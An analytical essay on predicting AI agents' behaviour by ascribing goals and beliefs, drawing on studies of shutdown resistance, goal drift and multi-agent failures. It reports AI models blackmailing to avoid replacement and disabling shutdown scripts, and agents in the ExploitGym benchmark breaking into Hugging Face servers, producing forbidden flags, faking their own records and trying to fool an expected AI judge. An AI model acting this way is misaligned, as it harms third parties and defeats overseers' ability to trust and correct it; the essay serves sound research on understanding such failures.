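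The results of a 2025 Anthropic experiment are harder to explain by an unfinished task. Models in a fictional company learned that a newer system with the same aims would replace them, and most still used blackmail even when the researchers had given them no explicit goal. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a wish to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the setup. Ascribing a survival goal failed in the maths test, but it may still have some predictive value elsewhere. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

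### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tasks came from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got into a target program, and its instructions allowed it to use only one specified weakness. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to break into under this rule.

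OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them, often those with impossible tasks, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, although the natural guess is that they wanted to steal the answers.

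Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the flags that the rules forbade. They had also read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that a model would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so any of these agents could have passed by handing in its flag. Instead, they spent days looking for a way to deceive the model they expected to judge them.

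| Forecast made from | What an agent with an impossible task should do |
|---|---|
| The stated goal | Keep trying the permitted weakness, then fail |
| OpenAI's setup and instructions | Work alone and attack only its own target |
| Wanting a pass, with true beliefs about the scoring | Hand in the forbidden flag within hours |
| Wanting a pass, with the false belief about the scoring | Study the scorer and try to make the flag look legitimate |
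| Wanting the answers | Look for solutions, and stop once it has the flag |

The fourth forecast fits best, but only because it includes the agents' false belief about the scoring. Dennett's recipe requires a separate explanation of any false belief, and the benchmark paper provides one here. A forecaster who knew that the agents wanted a pass but assumed that they understood the scoring would have predicted no attack.

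METR's main figures come from 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An AI system classified the motives in their written reasoning, and an agent could have several. Ninety-seven mentioned the scorer, 89 mentioned solutions or records of other runs, 66 mentioned shared equipment or credentials, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or other agents' records were the main motive for about 30%.

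These percentages are rough. METR had no time to check the classification carefully, and the two main motives were often hard to separate, since an agent might study someone else's run to learn about the scorer. GPT-5.6 Sol did the sorting, and about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on that same model. METR also found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

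The agents' actions are better evidence because they don't depend on the sorting. One agent that already knew its flag sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, most of them about making forbidden answers look legitimate. If it had only wanted the answer, it would have had no reason to continue.

The goal "a pass by any means" would be too strong, though. One agent refused to join the attack after recognising it as malicious. Another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. METR found that such concerns rarely changed what the agents did, but a forecaster who ignored them would have been wrong in these cases.

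Some agents also ended their own runs early to gather information for the others, and several described this as altruistic. But many of these volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing a forbidden flag, so they had little to lose. An agent that gave up a good chance of passing would be better evidence of a wish to help the group.

In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) describes hacking the site as a goal that another AI agent gave to hundreds of agents. METR's classification doesn't support this as a general account, since only 25 of the 100 agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Most seem to have joined because they expected the attack to serve a purpose they already had. Several had no clear idea how it would help and hoped to find something useful.

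We might also wrongly ascribe to the agents the goal of hiding from people. They worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions, and 7% of the runs that METR examined contained faked output. Yet they wrote about these plans openly in their reasoning, which OpenAI's staff could read. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), an account of the same inquiry, reported that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. METR warned that its search could have missed subtler attempts.

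These explanations were all made after the fact. Researchers could test them as predictions by truthfully telling similar agents that the flag alone decides the score. Agents that aim to pass should then submit the flag and stop, while agents that have developed a goal of breaking into systems should carry on. METR couldn't run this test on the internal OpenAI model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because it had no access to that model.

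### Two unknowns

In both the maths test and the Hugging Face attack, a forecaster could be wrong about the model's beliefs as well as its goal. In its reasoning, Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the non-compliant runs without an advance warning and in 89% of the much rarer non-compliant runs with one. A model that thinks it is in a puzzle may disable a shutdown script because it takes doing so to be part of the solution.

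*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad. If we know two of them, we can often work out the third, but many combinations of beliefs and desires can fit the same actions.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose the date test fails and the model can either repair the code or edit the test. Let *b* be the probability, in the model's view, that the test is out of date. Editing the test is worth *v*ₜ if the test is out of date and nothing otherwise, and repairing the code is worth *v*꜀ if the test is right and nothing otherwise. The model edits the test when

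*b* × *v*ₜ > (1 − *b*) × *v*꜀

We now vary the project's documentation and find that the model starts to edit the test as soon as the evidence gives a 25% chance that the test is out of date. At that point the two sides are equal, so *v*ₜ / *v*꜀ = (1 − *b*) / *b*. If the model believes what the documentation supports, *b* is 0.25 and the ratio is 3, so it values editing tests three times as much as repairing code. If the model distrusts the documentation and thinks the chance is 50%, the ratio is 1, and it has no preference for editing tests.

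Both models switch at the same point, so they behave identically however we vary the documentation, and more runs of this experiment won't tell them apart. We'd need to settle one of the unknowns another way, for example by letting the model confirm with the project's maintainer that the test is current. If it still edits the test, its goal is probably the explanation.

Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt for the easier case in which the observer knows the agent's goal. If the agent does nearly as well as possible under a wide range of changes to its environment, the observer can reconstruct an approximate model of what causes what by watching where the agent's choices switch. Levine adds that nobody can recover both the goal and the beliefs from behaviour alone without further assumptions. In his example, a delivery drone has a good goal but a bad belief, because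 its map marks a motorway as the customer's address. It sets the pizza down in traffic, and someone who saw only that might think it wanted to cause an accident.

Controlling what a model believes is hard, because the text we use to inform it may change more than one belief. The Google DeepMind researchers told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept to this identity so firmly that they thought its belief had really changed. Asking it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. When other prompts cast the model as a character, such as a secret service agent, it usually dropped the part as soon as they told it to stop role-playing. If the agent lies to the president in such a scenario, the lie alone doesn't show whether the model wants to deceive anyone or is writing what it takes to be fiction.

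A model's later behavior can sometimes settle which goal to ascribe to it. In one test, a user told Gemma 3, a small Google model, that a correct answer to a biology question would help him build a weapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma gave a wrong letter, which looked like deception, but it often added a sentence explaining that it was trying to obstruct him. A model that wanted to mislead him would have left out the explanation. Gemma more likely wanted to refuse while keeping to the requested format, although it may have wanted to deceive him and lacked the skill to hide it.

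Pipelines give us more evidence than chatbots because they act as well as write. If a chatbot contradicts itself, we have two statements and no way to tell which one it believes. If a coding agent writes that the test is current and then deletes it, the deletion is evidence that it didn't believe what it wrote. The agent's written reasoning helps too, and both METR and the Google DeepMind team relied on it. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced a model's answer, and a model that reasons without writing anything down would leave much less evidence.

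### A warning from research on apes

In the 1970s, several teams taught sign language to apes and reported that the animals were forming sentences. The psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs followed a teacher's prompt or repeated the teacher's signs. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues argued that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, risks the same mistakes. They criticised this research for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and clear theory, and using words such as "wants" and "pretends" when the data support only weaker claims.

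The shutdown tests are a good example of what worried them. The original results were striking, and the interpretation that the models were trying to survive lasted until someone ran a control in which the shutdown came after the task. The warning also applies to the Hugging Face findings, since METR had no control condition and had a model do most of the reading.

One reply is that control conditions can support a goal ascription as well as undermine one. In the Google DeepMind team's setup, the survival goal failed as an explanation, but the goal of following the user's priorities still predicted what three models did, and the controls could have shown otherwise.

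A second reply, from the Google DeepMind researchers, is that we can't state the worry about deceptive AI without words like "want" and "believe", because deception means trying to produce a false belief. They accept that purely behavioural tests, such as measuring whether a model acts differently when it becomes more obvious that it is being tested, might be more practical. But they take statements about a system's beliefs and goals to be claims about what it would do in other circumstances, so the two approaches differ less than they seem to.

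A forecaster can also ascribe too little purpose to an agent. Habit and imitation are rival hypotheses, and they should be judged by their predictions too. Imitation accounted for the signs of the chimpanzee Nim, which looked impressive until Terrace noticed that the teachers had supplied them. But nobody at OpenAI prompted the agents to spend days researching a scorer, and a forecaster who expected them to repeat familiar moves would have had trouble predicting it. The attack damaged Hugging Face whatever the agents wanted, but the choice of remedy depends partly on their motive. A clearer description of the scoring might have prevented the attack if the agents misunderstood it, but not if they would have found another reason to attack.

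The hardest cases will be those in which we see no misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since they may have learned to avoid detection. A sceptic could object that this makes both good and bad behaviour grounds for suspicion. The objection holds unless we can observe some difference between a well-behaved model and one that hides its misbehaviour, and METR thinks that telling them apart would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

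## When no single goal fits the behaviour

Suppose the project also has a test, written for an American customer, that requires the parser to read "12/31/2025" as 31 December. The pipeline's first attempt makes the parser read the day first, so the American test fails. Its second attempt makes the parser read the month first again, so the original test fails. The pipeline keeps alternating between these two versions, and the run ends after the fifth attempt with the American test failing.

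Ascribing a different goal doesn't help much here. If the pipeline wanted both tests to pass, it should have written a parser that handles both formats. If it wanted only one to pass, it shouldn't have undone its own repair. The control code explains more. The memory keeps only the last error message, so the third planning call doesn't receive the message showing that reading the day first breaks the American test. Someone who has read the code can expect the third attempt to repeat the first.

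### Falling back on the design

Dennett thought that we usually turn to the physical stance when something doesn't work as it should. If a match won't light, it helps to know that it is wet. But we can predict the effects of many faults without physics. If an alarm clock loses ten minutes a day, we can predict from the design stance when it will ring, without knowing whether it contains gears or transistors. So when a goal stops predicting a pipeline's behaviour, we should look at its design next, and at the hardware only if something like a server crash is likely.

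The intentional stance can also fail when nothing has broken, because it assumes a good design. Each part of the date-parsing pipeline works as its developer wrote it, but the memory holds only one error message, which is a poor design for a repair that has to pass two tests.

Even when no single goal describes the whole run, a smaller one is still useful. We can predict each edit by assuming the agent is trying to fix the latest error.

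### Failures that differ from run to run

If we run a pipeline twenty times from the same starting point, it may fail in several different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of this kind. They usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and close to 1 if the mistakes have almost nothing in common.

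For software repair, the researchers recorded which of a project's tests passed after each run. Suppose a project has ten tests. A consistent pipeline breaks the same two in every run, while an erratic one has a one-in-five chance of breaking each test in any run.

| Pipeline | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Erratic | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

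If a pipeline breaks the same tests every time, we can predict exactly which ones it will break, and a goal or a habit may explain why. But if each test fails at random one time in five, assuming a goal won't give us a better prediction than that failure rate.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on knowledge questions, software repair and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning and, in software repair, with the number of its actions. Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with more reasoning than the median for that question were about as accurate as the others, but their errors were less consistent.

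When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample, so a single answer to such a question is poor evidence that a model has survival as a goal.

The results for model size were mixed. Among the Qwen3 models, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and, less clearly, more random errors on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks came closer to the right point on average, but the scatter between their runs shrank more slowly. Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

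Many readers objected. *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. The measure rates a very capable model as highly incoherent if its few errors are random, and a broken model as perfectly coherent if it always gives the same answer. One of the researchers replied that the term had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. They revised their blog post but defended the paper's main results.

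The post also points out that a model can make the same mistake every time because it lacks an ability. If a weak model always breaks the same test, its error is all bias, but this doesn't show that breaking the test is its goal. Low error-incoherence therefore needs an explanation, which may or may not be a goal.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison between long and short reasoning. For many questions, a long argument can make more of the answer choices look plausible than a short one can. If so, the greater variation among long runs may come from the questions rather than the models. This is a fair objection to conclusions about how models work, but it matters less to a forecaster, who should expect long runs to differ more from one another whatever the cause.

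Agreement between runs is also different from consistency within a run. A pipeline might settle early in each run, at random, on either repairing the parser or editing the test, and then stick to its choice. Its outcomes would vary widely, but someone who had watched the first ten steps of a run could predict the rest from the goal it had chosen. By the replacement test, this goal would belong to the thread, not the model.

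The results also provide little evidence about pipelines that game their checkers, because Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers and believed that the training objectives for them had no serious faults. They expected that if the objective itself were wrong, consistent errors would dominate as models improve.

Repetition helps with random errors. Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question and found that the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. A developer can similarly run the date-parsing pipeline on five copies of the project and choose the repair that most runs produce. This wouldn't work for a pipeline that emails customers, because each run would send an email that can't be recalled.

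### Goals that change during a run

A pipeline can also start by pursuing its goal and later do something else. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) called this *goal drift* in *Technical Report* and measured it in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Some shares suited this goal and others suited a competing one, such as profit, so the researchers could tell from the agent's trades which goal it was following.

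They scored drift by comparing each test run with a run in which nothing pushed the agent off course:

drift = share of budget spent on the right shares, undisturbed − the same share in the test run

If the agent spends 80% of its budget on the right shares when undisturbed and 60% in the test, its drift is 0.2. Negative results counted as zero. A second score measured drift by omission, in which the agent kept shares it should have sold.

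In one test, the agent received news and emails that favoured the competing goal but contained no instruction to change goals. The four models' drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was cutting emissions. All the models drifted much less when the system prompt instructed them to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other one.

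In another test, the prompt told the agent to pursue profit first and to return to cutting emissions when the fund reached a certain size. The longer the profit phase, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to buying the right shares even after 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes kept a few shares it should have sold. Models generally drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong shares.

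One possible explanation for the drift is that the agents had come to want profit. Arike and colleagues tested some others. When they replaced the whole profit phase with one meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. They then replaced the agent's own replies during that phase with random strings, and agents with more of these strings in their history drifted more.

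An agent that copies random strings isn't pursuing profit, so this result suggests the drift came at least partly from models imitating what was already in the conversation, like the models that kept choosing the same door after the game's goal had changed. The evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant.

The agents' own reports don't settle the matter either. Models that drifted more were more likely to name profit as their goal when asked at the end, but a model whose history is full of profitable trades might say the same even if it was only imitating that history.

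Arike and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet continue each other's runs. GPT-4o mini drifted less in the runs Claude had begun than in its own. Claude bought some wrong shares when it continued GPT-4o mini's runs, which it never did in its own. The differences were usually too small to be statistically reliable, but they fit the idea that part of a goal can belong to the thread.

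If drift happens at a predictable point, a forecaster can ascribe one goal to the agent before that point and another afterwards. If the agent is copying its own earlier actions, it is better to forecast repetition. For example, suppose the date-parsing pipeline has to turn off a slow group of tests, repair the parser and turn the tests back on. Given these results, we would worry more that the pipeline will fail to turn the tests back on than that it will make a wrong edit.

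All four models are now old, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so well that Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare future models. Newer models may drift less in a task this simple, but real tasks are often longer and more complicated.

### Faults in the harness and between agents

Goals are harder to ascribe when several agents share the work. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven such systems, including two that simulate a software company with agents in different roles. They reported failure rates from 41% to 87% for six of them, but the tasks differed, so the rates don't show which system is best.

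Human annotators read the run records and developed a list of 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The shares below come from the April 2025 version of the paper and are shares of the failures found, not of all runs.

| Group | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 42% | Repeating finished steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop |
| Coordination between agents | 37% | Withholding information, ignoring another agent, not asking for clarification |
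| Checking the result | 21% | Stopping too early, checking incompletely or incorrectly |

The most common single failure was repeating a step, at about 17%. The agent might repeat a step because it wants to be thorough, or because the harness has dropped the record of the step and the agent can't tell that it is finished. A developer can test these explanations by restoring the record and checking whether the agent still repeats the step.

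The groups don't separate the harness from the model, so an agent that disobeys its task counts as a failure of specification even though the model may be at fault. Cemri and colleagues suspected that better models alone wouldn't be enough, just as a badly organised group of capable people can fail. When they improved the roles and structure of ChatDev, one of the simulated companies, its success rate rose by 15.6%, but many failures remained. The systems ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3, and a newer model might repeat itself less.

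When three expert annotators first independently labelled what had gone wrong in the same five runs, their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.88 after they discussed and rewrote the definitions over several rounds. An engineer who diagnoses a pipeline from one reading of a failed run should therefore not be very confident in the diagnosis.

Some failures happen before the agent's goal can make much difference. *MASLab* (2025), a study of many multi-agent methods run on shared code, describes a system called AgentVerse, in which a model must first list the agents to recruit in an exact format. With Qwen-2.5-14B, a small model, badly formatted replies caused 57% of the failures on a set of maths problems and 53% on a set of general questions. The study picked this case because it was an outlier. Still, someone predicting from the goal of solving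 the problem would expect a right or wrong answer, and the runs that failed this way produced no final answer.

The structure of a group can affect how it fails. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases in which groups of models estimated probabilities. When the agents criticised one another, the majority suppressed a correct minority view. When they worked in sequence, the later agents gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. When they had to reach a consensus, they settled near the middle. The study concludes that it appears feasible to predict a group's most likely kind of failure from its configuration alone. This would be a clear success for the design stance, but the evidence is weak because it consists of a few cases interpreted after the fact.

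Failures in deployed products can be simpler. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 documented incidents, including runaway loops, unlimited retries and agents that used up their budgets. The catalogue doesn't show how often such failures happen. An engineer can often find a missing retry limit by reading the code, while a user who sees only the repeated attempts may think the agent is unusually determined.

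### An order for finding the cause

When a forecast based on the goal fails, an engineer can check the possible causes in the order below, starting with the easiest to test. The last column applies each check to the run that kept switching between date formats.

| Check | Question | In the date-parsing run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harness | Did each call receive what it needed, and did the tools, memory and checker work? | Put both error messages in the planning call and run it again |
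| 2. Ability | Can the model do the work when the input is complete? | Ask it directly for a parser that handles both formats |
| 3. Beliefs | What did the model take to be true? | See whether it thinks the American test is out of date, then state that the test is current |
| 4. Goal | Does a different goal, stated in advance, predict new runs better? | Offer an easy way to pass both tests without a correct parser |
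| 5. Owner | Which part keeps that goal when we replace the others? | Swap the model, then the retry code |

Before looking for a cause, the engineer should run the pipeline several times from the same point. If it switches between formats in 18 of 20 runs, there is probably a stable cause to find. If it switches in only one, the engineer may learn more from the overall frequency of failures than from that run. If the failure did any damage, the engineer should first remove the relevant tool or permission, whatever the cause.

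We check the harness first because we can often do so by reading the logs, without assuming anything about what the model wants. The engineer can go through its parts one at a time. If the pipeline handles both formats as soon as it has both error messages, he can stop.

We check a model's ability before its beliefs because a model that can't write the parser will fail whatever it believes. We check beliefs before the goal because a missing file or an ambiguous sentence is easier to correct than a tendency from training. Dennett thought that we explain people who surprise us in a similar order. We ask what the goal belongs to last because we first need to know that the goal predicts something.

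The earliest mistake is usually the best place to start. *DCFA* (2026), a paper on tracing failures in multi-agent systems, notes that errors often cascade from one step to the next. If the planner misreads the American test at step 2, the wrong edit at step 20 may be a sensible response to a bad plan. The engineer should find the first step the forecast got wrong, correct it, and rerun the pipeline from there.

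A failure may also have more than one cause, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each. Suppose the pipeline fails in 18 of 20 runs before the engineer restores the lost error message and in 8 of 20 afterwards. The memory was then part of the problem, but he still has to do the remaining checks.

### Saving a goal by adding beliefs

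One objection is that nothing could ever count against a goal ascription, because we can make any record look rational by adding enough beliefs and desires. If the pipeline edits a test when we expected it to repair the parser, we can say it believed the test was wrong. If it then leaves a wrong test alone, we can say it didn't notice the mistake or wanted to be cautious.

It is true that one surprising run can't refute a goal. But each added belief makes our description longer, and the goal is a real pattern only if the whole description is shorter than the record it replaces. An invented example shows how to compare the costs. Suppose that in 20 runs the pipeline repairs the parser 15 times and edits the test 5 times. Here are four ways to account for this:

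1. **The goal alone.** The pipeline wants a correct parser, so we give "repair" a probability of 95% and "edit the test" 5%.
2. **Frequencies.** We give "repair" 75% and "edit the test" 25%, without mentioning a goal.
3. **A new belief for each exception.** The pipeline wants a correct parser, but in these five runs it happened to think that the test was wrong.
4. **One rule.** The pipeline wants a correct parser, and it thinks that the test is wrong whenever the project's notes mention a new date format. We assume that this fits all 20 runs and again give our forecasts a probability of 95%.

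For the third account, we have to say which five of the 20 runs were exceptions. There are 15,504 possibilities, so this takes about 14 bits. For the fourth, suppose we picked the rule from about a thousand equally plausible ones. Specifying it then takes 10 bits. The table shows the totals in bits, assuming the next 20 runs follow the same pattern. It leaves out the few bits needed to state the frequency.

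| Account | First 20 runs | Next 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Goal alone | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Frequencies | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| A new belief for each exception | 13.9 | 16.2 |
| One rule | 11.5 | 1.5 |

The separate beliefs seem to fit the first 20 runs slightly better than the frequencies do, but only because we chose them after seeing the results. We can't use them to predict which of the next 20 runs will be exceptions, so we have to go back to the frequencies. The single rule takes 10 bits to state once, and then saves almost 15 bits in every 20 runs.

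The exact penalty for adding a rule depends on how we count the alternatives, and people can disagree about that. The next 20 runs are a better test because everyone can score the same forecasts. Someone defending a goal-based explanation may attribute any number of beliefs to the agent, as long as they state those beliefs before the runs and accept the score. Some combinations of goals and beliefs, like the two explanations of a model that edits tests, will still tie until we find a situation where their predictions differ.

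### When to give up on a goal

Dennett's test can also rule a system out. Lancaster University's course page *The Intentional Stance* notes that a thing isn't an intentional system if beliefs and desires don't help us predict it. To apply the test to a pipeline, we need to know how much these predictions can fail before we rule it out.

How well a goal fits a pipeline's behaviour depends on how often the pipeline does what the goal recommends when it has other choices. A high failure rate alone doesn't show that the goal doesn't fit. A poor chess player may lose every game and still be easier to predict if we assume that he wants to win. Similarly, when the fault is in a compiled library, the goal may predict most of the pipeline's steps but none of its results.

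Suppose a pipeline has four possible actions at each step, and a forecaster knows from past runs how often it takes the best one for its goal. He gives the best action that probability and divides the rest equally among the other three. The table shows how many bits he gains per step over giving all four actions equal probability, and how many steps he needs to gain ten bits in total, or odds of about a thousand to one.

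| Takes the best action | Gain per step | Steps for ten bits |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.37 | 8 |
| 70% | 0.64 | 16 |
| 50% | 0.21 | 49 |
| 40% | 0.08 | 129 |
| 30% | 0.01 | about 1,080 |
| 25% | 0 | never |

At 40%, predicting from the goal is still better than guessing, but it is of little practical use for a pipeline that runs for thirty steps. An overconfident forecaster loses this advantage sooner. One who always assigns the best action a 70% probability, as in the earlier ten-step example, does worse than an even guess when the pipeline takes that action less than 47% of the time.

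The goal also has to be a better predictor than the pipeline's habits in runs where the two lead to different actions. But one odd habit, like GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to a useless key, isn't a reason to abandon a goal that still predicts most of the moves.

The kind of failure matters as well as the rate. The goal is useless for predicting how a run ends if the harness usually ends it for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a badly formatted reply. It is also useless if the pipeline's choices vary widely from run to run and we can't connect the variation with anything the model has read or done. If two agents keep reversing each other's work, one goal for the whole pipeline will predict badly, though each agent may be easy to predict from its own goal.

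A goal that fails to predict a pipeline's behaviour may predict it well after an engineer changes the pipeline. While the date-parsing pipeline's memory holds only one error message, the engineer should predict its runs from the code and expect it to keep switching between formats. If he changes the memory to keep all the messages and the pipeline then handles both formats in most runs, including runs with a new format, the goal of getting the tests to pass will be a good predictor again.
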